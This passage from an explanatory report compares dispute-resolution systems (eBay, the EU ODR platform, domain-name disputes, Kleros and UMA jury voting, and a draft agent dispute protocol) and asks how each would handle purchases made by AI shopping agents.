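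Agents can create long chains of such dealings within minutes. In *AGNT2*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) expect a single task to involve 10 to 100 or more paid requests, and most disputes to be about the quality of the work. One agent might transcribe a recording, a second translate the transcript and a third summarise the translation. If the transcript is nonsense, the summary is worthless too, although the other two agents did their jobs. They propose payments that all go through or all fail together. That protects the customer, but the translator and the summariser would go unpaid because of someone else's error. It would be fairer for whoever supplied the bad transcript to pay them.

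Escrow also holds no more than the price. In case C, escrow could return Ana's $400, but the $2,500 to restore her records would have to come from elsewhere, such as a bond, which is money an agent's operator locks up in advance to pay for harm.

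## How have online platforms settled disputes in bulk?

A chargeback or an escrow refund requires someone to decide who is right, and for a $400 order that decision has to be cheap. Online marketplaces faced the same problem in the 1990s, when large numbers of strangers began buying low-priced goods from each other. They turned to online dispute resolution (ODR), in which people negotiate, mediate or decide a dispute through a website or software. eBay built the largest such system. The European Union also built one, but almost nobody used it. ICANN, the organisation that oversees internet addresses, created one through which a holder can lose an address.

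### How eBay handled a complaint

eBay first sent disputes to outside mediators, then took over the work itself in 2003. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, describes the process he ran there until 2011. Software asked the buyer what had gone wrong. The buyer and seller then negotiated through the site, and eBay or PayPal, the payment company it owned, decided the cases they could not settle. Either side could move a case to the next stage.

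Buyers on eBay chose their problem from lists instead of writing their own first message. The software turned their choices into a polite message, because eBay had found that conversations that started angrily usually stayed angry. Sellers could write freely. eBay also used the complaints to learn how to prevent new ones. Many disputes were about who paid for returning an item, so it asked sellers to state their return terms in detail when they listed goods. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

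*eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes eBay's deadlines at the time. If Ana had bought her aprons on eBay and they had not arrived, she would have had 30 days from the delivery date to contact Ben through the site. After three business days without a solution, she could have asked eBay to decide. eBay would have told her within 48 hours whether she would get back the price and original postage.

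That would have settled most of case A. It would not have helped in case B, because eBay covered only goods that did not arrive or did not match the listing, and Ben's 400 aprons matched it. Case C would also have been outside the scheme, since a refund never exceeded the price. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose battery sets fire to the buyer's home. The buyer gets back the price of the phone and has to go to court for the rest. This limit is harsh, but it let eBay decide quickly because nobody had to value the buyer's loss.

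### Where the 60 million disputes come from

Articles about online dispute resolution often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and that software resolves 90% of them. Both figures appear in Rule's *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (2010), the slides for a talk in Washington that November. The total had grown quickly. Ethan Katsh, who ran eBay's first pilot project in 1999, put it at about 40 million for 2008, according to Bruns's notes on one of his talks, *Conflict (and Dispute Resolution) Is a Growth Industry* (2009).

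Later writers repeated the 60 million figure without a new count. Rule's 2017 article cites a 2015 BBC story, and *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) cites Rule's article. The figure therefore describes eBay in about 2010, when it still owned PayPal.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds because tens of millions of these disputes each year were sellers' complaints that a winning bidder had not paid, which software handled without staff. The seller still had the goods and wanted back only eBay's fee, usually no more than 1 to 2% of the price, or $1 to $2 on a $100 item. The seller could give the bidder a strike, and eBay suspended bidders who collected too many in a short time. It automatically granted a bidder's first appeal against a strike. First appeals were 98% of the total, so staff had to read only a few thousand appeals a year.

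Disputes about missing or misdescribed goods needed people more often. Tsurel and colleagues, some of whom worked at eBay, report that staff still decided most disputes and that one reviewer could decide only a handful an hour. Simple rules were enough to settle a case in which a parcel's tracking had stopped moving, but they would not have been enough when a buyer said that a phone box had arrived empty. The reviewer rejected that claim after finding that the same buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes.

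### The EU platform that traders ignored

The EU opened its online dispute resolution (ODR) platform in 2016 as a single multilingual website for complaints about online purchases. A consumer filed a complaint, and if the trader agreed within 30 days, it could go to an approved dispute body, which would mediate or decide the dispute outside court. The platform did not decide disputes itself.

Few complaints on the EU's online dispute resolution platform reached a dispute body. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) reports that the platform had two to three million visitors a year, most of whom left within seconds. About 2% of visitors contacted a trader. Of those traders, 2% agreed to use a dispute body, about 40% contacted the consumer privately to settle, and most of the others never replied. About 400 complaints a year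 reached a dispute body, and half of those were turned away.

The percentages are rough. If 400 complaints were 2% of the total, consumers filed about 20,000 a year, which is less than 1% of visitors. On the same assumption, traders tried to settle about 8,000 of them privately, so the platform probably helped people in more than the 200 cases officially counted. The Commission did not report how many of those people got any money.

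*Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024) stopped new complaints to the European Union's online dispute resolution platform on 20 March 2025 and closed the platform on 20 July. The official reason was that 200 cases a year did not justify the cost. The Commission expected to save about €500,000 a year, or €2,500 per case. It also expected businesses to save €370 million a year because they would no longer need an email address for these complaints. That estimate is doubtful because it assumes that 3.7 million online retailers each checked the address every working day.

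The EU's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) puts more pressure on traders to use the existing dispute bodies, rather than creating another place to file complaints. A trader based in the EU generally has 20 working days to say whether it will take part, or up to 30 in complex cases. The directive also gives people the right to have a person review an automated decision, and it requires the Commission to provide an online tool that directs consumers to the right dispute body. It came into force on 19 January 2026, but member states still have to write it into national law, as Mondaq's *New rules on dispute resolution for e-commerce* explains.

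A trader can still refuse to take part. If it does not reply, the dispute body may treat its silence as a refusal and close the case. National law will determine whether the trader faces a penalty, according to Conventus Law's *The New Alternative Dispute Resolution Framework*. Member states can also make participation compulsory, and the directive singles out air travel as an industry where traders often do not take part. These rules do not cover Ana, who bought for a business, unless her country opens its dispute bodies to very small firms.

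### Domain names and the registrars who control them

ICANN adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) in 1999 to deal with people who register other companies' brand names as internet addresses. Everyone who registers a .com address accepts the policy as part of the contract. A trademark owner who wants the address has to prove three things:

- The address is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark.
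- The holder has no right to it or legitimate interest in it.
- The holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

The holder has 20 days to answer, and one or three experts then decide on the documents. A case usually takes about two months. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, handles the most of these cases. Its standard fee for up to five addresses is $1,500 with one expert or $4,000 with three. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar, the company that manages the registration, cancels or transfers the address. The holder can prevent this by going to court within ten business days. Nobody has to find the holder or collect any money, so the system works even against someone who is anonymous and lives abroad.

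WIPO received 6,282 cases in 2025, including some under similar policies for national addresses. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) notes that this was only slightly more than the 6,192 of 2023. WIPO (2026) has resolved more than 80,000 cases in 25 years, about as many disputes as eBay received every 12 hours in 2010. The $1,500 fee explains much of the difference, because it is worth paying to protect a valuable brand but not to settle a dispute over 40 aprons.

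Critics say the UDRP favours trademark owners, who choose the provider that hears the case. Rule argues that owners took their cases to whichever provider seemed friendliest, while fairer providers got none. The fact that trademark owners win most cases is weak evidence of bias, because few companies would pay $1,500 to pursue a hopeless claim and many domain holders never defend themselves. The power to choose the provider is a more serious problem because it gives every provider a financial reason to please trademark owners. WIPO has real competition, since other providers issued about 44% of the decisions in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*, but those providers have the same incentive.

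Rule's team fixed this when it adapted the UDRP for car sellers who wanted eBay to discount unfair reviews. It assigned cases in turn to three outside firms and charged $130 per case so that sellers would not contest every bad review.

### Why the EU platform failed

| | eBay | EU platform | Domain names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes a year | More than 60 million (2010) | About 200 (2023) | 6,282 at WIPO (2025) |
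| Cost of complaining | Free for buyers | Free or a small fee | $1,500 or more |
| Does the other side have to take part? | Yes, to keep using the site | No | Yes, under the registration contract |
| If the other side is silent | The buyer wins if tracking shows no delivery | The case ends | The experts decide without the holder |
| Who carries out the result | eBay and PayPal | Usually the trader | The registrar |

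eBay's control of accounts and payments made its other rules effective. A rule that the buyer wins when the seller is silent achieves nothing unless someone can take the seller's money. The EU platform had no such power, so a trader lost nothing by ignoring a complaint. The new duty to reply is only a small improvement, since a trader can comply by saying no.

Weak powers were only part of the problem, since more than 99% of visitors did not file a complaint. Many had probably followed the link that every online shop had to display. When the Commission explained the platform better on its home page, requests fell. By then, large marketplaces had also built their own complaint systems, where buyers could get a faster answer.

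### Was eBay a fair judge?

eBay earned a fee on every sale, so it was judging its own customers. The company's usual reply was that it neither bought nor sold anything, a point that Rule (2009), in *Online Dispute Resolution and the UDRP*, made to an audience at WIPO. He later admitted that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, because it also set the fees, suspended accounts and decided which listings to promote.

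Fortune's *eBay's got a PayPal problem* (2012) reported that many angry sellers threatened to close their accounts because PayPal was holding their money. The company replied that its earnings on those balances were not material to its business. When sellers learned that computers were deciding some disputes, eBay said its algorithms followed the same process as its staff, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). Using the same process would make the decisions consistent, but that process can still favour one side.

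Tsurel and colleagues examined 72,023 eBay disputes from 2010 to 2019 in which a reviewer had ruled for one side, and sellers won 59.6% of them. This does not prove that eBay favoured sellers, because the sample leaves out disputes that the two sides settled or that someone lost by not replying, and sellers with a poor defence had probably dropped out in one of those ways. But sellers did have more experience, averaging 11 times as many transactions as buyers. Rule accepts that this gives them a systematic advantage and says designers have to compensate for it.

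The evidence on whether buyers came back after losing is mixed. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, compared buyers' spending in the three months before a given month with their spending in the three months after it. Buyers who did not complain that month spent 108% as much afterwards as before, compared with 114% for buyers who complained and 117% for those who settled with the seller. Even buyers who lost increased their spending by more than those who did not complain. Only the few whose cases took more than six weeks did worse than buyers who did not complain.

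Tsurel and colleagues found instead that buyers purchased less after a dispute. They counted the purchases of 532,552 buyers in the seven weeks before a dispute and the seven weeks after. Purchases fell to 86% of the earlier level for buyers who won and 82% for those who lost. In the seven weeks after the dispute, 9% of winners and 12% of losers bought nothing.

Both studies have weaknesses. The buyers in the later one had been unusually active just before the dispute, so their activity would probably have fallen anyway, and the researchers did not compare them with buyers who had no dispute. Rule made that comparison, but people who bother to complain may already be more attached to the site. When he published his results, he also ran a company that sold dispute software. Losing a dispute seems to have driven away few buyers, but a buyer who wrongly loses $20 may return only because the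 site has the best prices.

### Which features would work for agents?

Structured complaints suit software. Ana's agent could attach the signed order and the tracking record, and Ben's agent could check them and offer a refund within seconds. Fixed fields also leave less room for planted instructions than free text. But some disputes depend on details that no form covers. In one eBay case, a buyer complained that a "large" bag was too small, and the reviewer ruled for the seller because the listing gave the exact measurements.

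Default outcomes need more care. An agent can answer a complaint in a second, but Ben should not lose $400 because his agent was offline for an hour. He should have a few days to reply, starting when he himself has been able to see the complaint. A more likely problem is a seller's agent that automatically contests everything, so that no case ever ends by default. Such an agent could satisfy a duty to reply, such as the EU's, without helping anyone. The duty should be to supply relevant evidence, such as a tracking number, and a seller who sends none should lose.

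Strikes for repeat offenders should count against the person or company behind an agent, since an agent is easy to rename. eBay's practice of granting every first appeal would be risky, because it depended on buyers not knowing about it. A fraudster whose agents discovered the rule could open 1,000 accounts and win the first appeal on each.

Control of the money is the hardest feature to copy. When an agent buys directly from a shop's website, no marketplace stands between the two sides, and only a card network or an escrow operator could enforce a decision. Agent providers could set up dispute services, but each would then be judging its own software, a worse conflict of interest than eBay's. Assigning cases to outside firms in turn, as eBay did for car sellers, would be fairer.

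### When agents file millions of claims

Suppose a platform receives 60 million disputes a year and people have to decide 10% of them. If each reviewer decides five an hour and works 1,600 hours a year, the platform needs 750 reviewers. If agents file ten times as many disputes and the share that needs a person stays the same, it needs 7,500.

Many of the extra claims would be honest. Few people spend half an hour trying to recover $5, but an agent would do it for them. Others would be speculative. A $20 claim with a 5% chance of success would bring in $1 on average, so it is worth filing if filing costs a cent.

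A refundable deposit would discourage speculative claims without deterring many honest ones. Suppose the buyer pays $2 and gets it back only if she wins. A speculative $20 claim with a 5% chance of success would then lose her 90 cents on average (5% × $20 − 95% × $2), while an honest one with an 80% chance would still gain her $15.60. The EU directive similarly encourages dispute bodies to refund small filing fees when a complaint is justified. Sellers should risk a deposit too, or their agents will have no reason to concede.

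Mass filing can also give ordinary people power over a large company. In 2021 Amazon stopped requiring US customers to use private arbitration after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual claims over its Echo speakers. Amazon had agreed to pay the filing fees, which came to tens of millions of dollars. If AI agents filed complaints for customers, companies that rely on most customers not bothering to complain would face the same pressure.

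Sometimes a single fault will cause many claims. If a faulty update makes one provider's shopping agent place 5,000 orders for ten times the intended quantity, deciding each case from scratch would be wasteful. The EU directive lets dispute bodies combine similar cases as long as they inform the consumers. A decision-maker could decide once whether the update caused the errors, then check only the quantity and price of each order.

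## Can paid jurors on a blockchain decide disputes?

If Ana's $400 is in an escrow contract, someone still has to decide who gets it, and a blockchain has no staff to do this, as eBay does. Kleros, which has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 2018, pays strangers to vote on each dispute. UMA, which settles contested bets on the prediction market Polymarket, lets everyone who has locked up its token vote. Both systems reward people for voting with the majority. This produces decisions from people nobody has vetted, but also gives voters a reason to guess how others will vote.

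### How a Kleros case works

Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, set out the procedure. Suppose the escrow contract for the aprons names Kleros as its arbitrator, and no aprons arrive on Friday:

1. Ana opens a dispute and pays the jurors' fees. The contract can require Ben to deposit the same amount. If he doesn't, he loses by default, and if he does, the winner gets the deposit back.
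2. Both sides upload evidence, such as the signed offer and the tracking record.
3. Software draws three jurors at random from people who have staked (locked up) Kleros's token, PNK, in a court for that type of dispute. Someone who stakes more tokens has a better chance of selection.
4. The jurors choose from outcomes listed in the escrow contract, such as "refund Ana", "give Ben another week" or "pay Ben". A court can make them submit a hash of their vote first and reveal the vote later, so that they cannot copy each other.
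5. Jurors who chose the winning outcome share the fees. Those who did not lose a deposit from their stake, and the winners share that too.
6. The loser can appeal to a panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. After the last appeal, the escrow contract pays out.

Each court sets its own fees. At $15 per juror, the first ruling would cost $45, the first appeal $105, the second $225 and the third $465, which is more than the aprons cost. Outsiders can pay the appeal fees for a side they expect to win, in return for part of the other side's stake, so a party with little money can still challenge a bad ruling.

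Larger panels are harder for one person to control. Someone who owns 30% of the staked tokens has about a 22% chance of getting at least two of three seats, a 13% chance of at least four of seven, and a 5% chance of at least eight of 15. Lesaege and colleagues propose that if an attacker owns more than half, token holders could split Kleros into two versions as a last resort. They hope nobody else would want to use the version in which the attacker keeps tokens.

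A technical standard called ERC-792 separates the "arbitrable" contract, which holds the money, from the "arbitrator" contract, which supplies the ruling. The arbitrable contract sends the fee and the number of possible outcomes, and the arbitrator contract returns the number of the winning outcome. Ana and Ben could therefore use the same escrow program with an arbitrator other than Kleros, even a single person they both trust, though the standard doesn't ensure that the arbitrator is competent or fair.

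### Why would strangers vote honestly?

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked as well if both people had gone there, but many people expected a stranger to think of the station. Kleros relies on similar reasoning. A juror who sees that the parcel arrived on Monday expects the other jurors to notice too, so the truth is the safest guess of how they will vote.

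This works less well if jurors can guess the majority without reading the evidence. In Cyberjustice's *Kleros*, the project answers critics who fear lazy voting by arguing that a lazy juror will lose money on average. That depends on the size of the deposit. Suppose buyers win 70% of cases, and jurors earn a $15 fee if they match the final ruling and lose a $30 deposit if they don't. Leaving aside any share of other jurors' deposits, someone who always votes for the buyer makes $1.50 per case (70% × $15 − 30% × $30). With a $60 deposit, that juror loses $7.50 per case, while a careful juror who matches the final ruling 95% of the time still earns $11.25. But a larger deposit also means that an honest juror with an unpopular view loses more money by voting for it.

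### A bribe that may cost nothing

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a more serious problem, which he credits to the researcher Andrew Miller. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had himself proposed an early version of this kind of voting. In the simplest version, each juror gets $15 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Suppose the evidence favours Ana, and Ben promises $16 to every juror who votes for him and ends up in the minority. A juror's earnings are then:

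| | Vote for Ana | Vote for Ben, no bribe | Vote for Ben, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for Ana | $15 | $0 | $16 |
| Most others vote for Ben | $0 | $15 | $15 |

With the bribe, voting for Ben pays a juror more whatever the other jurors do, so jurors do not have to believe that his plan will work. If they all follow their financial interest, Ben wins and owes nothing, because he promised to pay the jurors who voted for him only if they lost. Secret voting does not prevent this, because jurors can prove how they voted when they claim the bribe.

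Deposits raise the amount Ben must promise. If a losing juror also forfeits $30, he has to offer more than $45. Buterin prefers putting a larger deposit at risk when the vote is closer. Ben still pays nothing if he succeeds, but jurors must believe that he could pay.

Another defence is to let a later vote decide who was right in an earlier one, as appeals do in Kleros. Suppose two of the three jurors vote for Ben, and the appeal panel then rules for Ana. The third juror receives all three fees and both lost deposits, a total of $105. Ben would have had to promise each juror more than $135 to outbid that. Buterin objects that jurors who expect an attacker to buy the final round have a reason to vote the attacker's way in every earlier round.

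He also considers letting jurors coordinate so that 51% vote for the truth and 49% collect the bribe. This fails because each juror would earn more by always taking the bribe.

Buterin concedes that such systems may work in practice because some people are honest even when it costs them money. Ben would also find it hard to hide a bribe from Ana, since he has to advertise it to jurors he cannot identify in advance. Kleros tells appeal jurors to look for evidence of bribery, so Ana could cite the offer in an appeal. In a dispute over a $400 order, jurors are more likely to be careless than bribed.

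### Claims that stand unless someone objects

It would be wasteful to call a jury for every sale when most sellers deliver. UMA instead runs an "optimistic oracle". An oracle supplies a smart contract with facts from outside the blockchain, and this one accepts a claim unless someone risks money to challenge it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traces how this works on Polymarket:

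1. Someone proposes an answer, such as "Yes", and posts a bond.
2. If nobody objects in time, the answer stands. The window lasts from two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).
3. Anyone who objects also posts a bond. The first challenge resets the question, and someone has to propose an answer again.
4. A further challenge can send the question to people who have staked UMA tokens. They vote within about two to four days, and those who vote against the final answer lose part of their stake.

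Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Most challenges seem to catch proposals made too early rather than fraud. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes ended in the verdict "too early".

A similar rule would suit deliveries. Ben's system would report that the aprons had arrived, and the escrow contract would pay him unless Ana objected within two days. The weakness is that a false claim also succeeds if nobody checks it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, who combine UMA's method with ERC-792 arbitration, calculate when a challenge is worthwhile:

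expected gain = p × claimant's bond − (1 − p) × challenger's bond − cost of checking

Here p is the probability that the challenge succeeds. If each bond is $20 and checking costs $5, an outsider needs to be more than 62.5% sure of winning. Ana has more reason to object because her $400 is at stake, but she has to notice in time. Her agent should check the tracking record automatically and alert her before the window closes.

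### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In 2025 Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He usually wore military-style clothes, but in late June he appeared in a black jacket and trousers. The BBC and Reuters called the outfit a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket caught in crossfire over Zelenskyy suit bet*. But in May UMA had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit.

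The token holders voted 93.25% for "No" and 5.44% for "Yes", and the market closed as "No" on 8 July, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Trading had reached $242 million, but that figure counts every trade, including resales of the same bet, so less money than that depended on the vote.

Critics blamed large token holders. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on these markets, reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Voters can also hold bets on the question they are deciding. Someone who bought a million shares in the answer expected to lose, at five cents each, would turn $50,000 into $1 million if the vote favored that answer.

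UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that manipulation would make the token worthless. Liu and colleagues point out that this deterrent does not depend on how much a voter can gain from a particular bet, and that a fall in the token's price compensates nobody. *SoK* adds that a lower price would make the next attack cheaper.

The suit vote is weak evidence of manipulation. "Yes" never traded above 20 cents in the market's final days, so most traders expected "No", and the ruling in May gave voters an obvious answer to agree on. But voters also had a financial reason to follow that ruling even if they thought it was wrong, which is a problem in itself. Unlike Schelling's strangers, they can also talk to each other before deciding. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them arguing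 over outcomes in an online chatroom.

The evidence against an earlier vote is better. In March 2025, a market had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. It closed on "Yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. A large UMA holder had cast many votes for that answer, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

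### Reforms and new disputes

UMA has since added an option to let only approved people propose answers. This should reduce premature answers, but it does not change who votes. Polymarket's question creators can also publish clarifications, and its administrators can settle a question manually under certain conditions.

Liu and colleagues want to add a second, trusted reviewer. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and ask for a review, and voters who backed a false answer would lose their stake, which could compensate the people they harmed. In a simulation based on past markets, rewards of up to about $120 per dispute attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that the system accepted. Paying $120 is affordable for a bet worth millions, but it would be 30% of the price of Ana's aprons. The reviewer also brings back the trusted authority that token voting was supposed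 to replace.

The disputes have continued in 2026. A $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Traders also bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. It sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and 98.6% of the voting power supported "No" (The Block, *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*). Traders sued over that ruling. A lawsuit alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). In December, a market on the bitcoin of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, went to final review after challengers had disputed "Yes" twice (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts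 Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

The Iran and Strategy disputes were about wording, and ordinary sales have the same problem. "By Friday" could mean that Ben ships the aprons by Friday or that Ana receives them by then. Two agents can specify which one they mean in one line before the sale, which costs far less than a vote afterwards.

### Will a court enforce the ruling?

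If the $400 is in escrow, the contract pays the winner automatically, so nobody needs a court to carry out the ruling. A court matters if the money is somewhere else, or if the loser sues to get it back. Lesaege and colleagues say they use the word "arbitration" informally and leave the legal status of Kleros's decisions open. If a ruling does not count as an arbitration award, Ben may still be able to sue Ana for the price, just as he could after a chargeback.

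Under the New York Convention of 1958, more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad. The winner must give the court the award and the written agreement to arbitrate. The court can refuse to enforce the award on limited grounds, including these:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The loser had no proper notice or could not present a case.
- The tribunal or its procedure differed from what the parties had agreed.
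- Local law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or enforcement would violate public policy.

Kleros could have trouble with several of these. If Ben's agent accepted the arbitration clause and received the only notice of the dispute, he might argue that he never had a chance to defend himself. He also cannot check whether an anonymous juror is related to Ana. Because jurors earn money by agreeing with each other, he could say they have a financial interest in the outcome. Many national laws also require arbitrators to sign their award and give reasons, but a Kleros ruling is essentially a count of votes.

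A Mexican case avoided some of these problems by using a human arbitrator. A landlord claimed unpaid rent under a lease that provided for arbitration with the help of Kleros. The arbitrator put the dispute to Kleros jurors, who sided with the landlord, and then wrote their decision into a conventional award. A court in the state of Jalisco enforced the award in 2021. The case shows that an arbitrator can use a Kleros vote, but not that a court would enforce the vote alone. The case was also domestic, so it did not test the New York Convention.

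The UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, published in the same year, go further. People who adopt them agree to be legally bound by the result of an automatic process, which can include a decision by a panel or an AI agent that the digital system carries out itself. Other disputes go to human arbitrators, who aim to decide within 30 days and can transfer digital assets directly. The parties may stay anonymous to each other but must identify themselves to the tribunal. A contract between two agents could adopt the rules in one sentence, though a foreign court would still apply its own tests before enforcing an award.

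### Which disputes suit paid jurors?

Paid jurors are most useful for small disputes about digital work, where the money is already in escrow and everyone can examine the same evidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easily someone can verify the result and by how far success is a matter of taste. Jurors can easily verify that a website lacks a page the customer ordered. But if the customer complains that a logo is ugly, jurors may vote the way they expect the other jurors to vote.

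Physical facts are harder to decide this way, because three jurors can read a tracking record but cannot feel whether the cloth is too thin. Technical questions require a court with enough qualified jurors, and an appeal may move the case to a more general court with fewer experts. Confidential evidence is also hard to use. In case C, Ana would have to show anonymous jurors the logs of a system that holds her customers' data.

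Even for suitable disputes, a trusted company may be cheaper. A company reviewer who earns $30 an hour and decides five cases an hour costs $6 per case, while three jurors paid $15 each cost $45. The extra cost makes sense mainly when the two sides can't agree on a company to trust, for instance because they live in different countries and met through their agents an hour earlier.

Case A would suit Kleros if Ben's system had signed an offer to deliver by Friday 12 June and the carrier's record showed that nothing had arrived. Ana should win back her $400, and Ben would pay the $45 in fees if the contract makes the loser pay. Her win would be less certain if the agents had mentioned Friday only while bargaining, because jurors might disagree about whether it was a promise or an estimate.

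The agents could avoid most of this by writing a precise condition into the escrow contract, such as a refund if the carrier records no delivery by 6 p.m. on Friday. The carrier's record would then settle an ordinary dispute over late delivery, and jurors would be needed only if someone disputed the record.

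## What do dispute procedures written for agents propose?

Ana's and Ben's agents could agree on a refund condition for every sale, but they would have to write it from scratch each time and settle who decides if it fails. Since October 2025, several companies have proposed standard procedures that agents could use instead. The most detailed is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which Stone (2026) sets out in *ADRP* for the company SwarmSync.AI.

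Stone's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it. Its status page lists no responsible IETF officer and an expiry date of 8 March 2027. There is no sign that anyone has used the draft. Stone requires a 90-day trial before release, and his September version still lists that trial as future work.

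### Disputes that software can settle

A signed log can prove what an agent did without proving that its user wanted the result, as with the ticket with the 40-minute connection. Stone therefore divides disputes into two classes.

Software settles disputes that only require checking records, such as whether someone altered the log, or whether the agent exceeded its mandate or used an expired permission. Arbitrators decide disputes that need judgement, such as complaints about poor quality or unclear instructions. They also decide disputes over missed deadlines, unless the order states the deadline in a form that software can read.

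In case A, software could settle the dispute if the order contained "Friday 12 June, 6 p.m.", but arbitrators would have to decide it if the agents mentioned Friday only while bargaining. Software could also settle case B if Ana's mandate allowed 40 aprons and her agent ordered 400. But that order should never have gone through, because the same check could have run before the payment, as it does in AP2.

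Stone forbids sending these disputes to arbitrators, but the only checking routine he publishes requires an arbitrator's signed ruling as input. The routine verifies the signature and passes the result to whoever holds the money, without comparing the 400 aprons ordered with the 40 allowed.

### Acceptance criteria

Stone requires every order to include acceptance criteria, the checks that decide whether the result counts as delivered. He allows four types, which Ana's order could use like this:

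- A text pattern: the name on the proof must read "Ana's Café".
- A data format: the delivery report must contain a quantity and a tracking number.
- A short program: the carrier must have recorded delivery by 6 p.m. on Friday.
- A request for review: someone has to judge the print quality.

If the result passes every automatic check, any dispute ends. If the order has no checks, or a check requires review, the dispute goes to arbitrators. If the buyer does not object in time, normally within 72 hours, the goods count as accepted and the seller gets the money.

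This works well for digital products because software can examine them directly. With aprons, it can only examine data about them, so it would pass a delivery of 35 aprons if Ben's system reported 40.

The rules also conflict over purchases like Ana's flight. Stone sends disputes to arbitrators when a result passes every check but is useless to the buyer. Under his rule on automatic checks, however, passing them all ends the dispute. He does not say which rule takes priority.

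Few people would write such checks themselves, so any service that uses ADRP must offer a tool that turns plain English into checks. Stone leaves the design of the tool open. If the tool runs on a language model, it could misunderstand the request just as the agent might. In Stone's example, a business wants a hotel in Portland, Oregon, but asks only for "Portland", and its agent books one in Portland, Maine. If the tool had turned that request into a check on the city's name, the booking would have passed.

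Nobody knows how many disputes these checks would settle. Stone writes that about 40% of Kleros cases depend on unclear instructions, and that eBay, Upwork and other platforms settle at most 60 to 95% of disputes automatically, but he gives no source for either figure. He credits the design to a brainstorming session among software agents. One agent put the chance that a typical order would have good enough checks at 35 to 45%, and another put it at 25%. Both estimates are guesses, and only the trial could replace them with measurements.

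The draft also does not match the current version of AP2, which no longer has the cart mandate where Stone puts the criteria.

### What a claim would cost

ADRP has three tiers. The lowest allows no disputes at all, whatever the price, so a buyer would need to know the tier before paying. In the middle tier, AI panels decide disputes over sales of up to $1,000. Human panels decide the rest. The filing fee is 10% of the price, with a minimum of $1 for an AI panel and $50 for a human one. Applied to cases A and B, and to a purchase of 32 cents, the average x402 payment on Base, the rules give these figures:

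| | 32-cent purchase | Case A, $400 | Case B, $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | $1 | $40 | $400 |
| Time to file | 72 hours | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Who decides | AI panel | AI panel | Human panel |
| Time to decide | 4 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Arbitrators' pay | $0.50 | $8 | $80 |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Appeal fee | $1.50 | $60 | $600 |

In case A, Ana gets her $40 back if she wins. If she loses, she forfeits half of it when she brought new evidence and all of it when the panel finds her claim frivolous. Even if she risks the whole fee, a $400 claim is worth filing when her chance of winning is above about 9% (40 ÷ 440), so the fee discourages only weak claims.

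The time limit is a bigger problem. If the aprons were due at 6 p.m. on Friday, 72 hours would give her until 6 p.m. on Monday, while card networks generally allow 120 days. Stone does not specify when the 72 hours begin if nothing arrives.

The $1 minimum effectively shuts out claims under a dollar. A buyer who risks $1 to recover 32 cents needs about a 76% chance of winning to break even, before counting the time it takes. The arbitrators' pay doesn't work at this size either, because it comes out of the losing side's money in escrow, and escrow contains only 32 cents.

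As one defence against spam, Stone suggests limiting each principal's disputes to 0.5% of their transactions over the past 30 days. This would also block Ana, who would need 200 purchases in that period to file a single dispute unless the service rounds up.

In case B, Ana must pay the $400 fee while escrow holds her $4,000. If her mandate allowed only 40 aprons, she should win. If her agent wrote 400 into the mandate and she approved it, the order matches the mandate. Stone admits that his design only partly solves this problem. Ana could still argue that the aprons are useless to her, and the human panel could then refund her, pay Ben or split the money.

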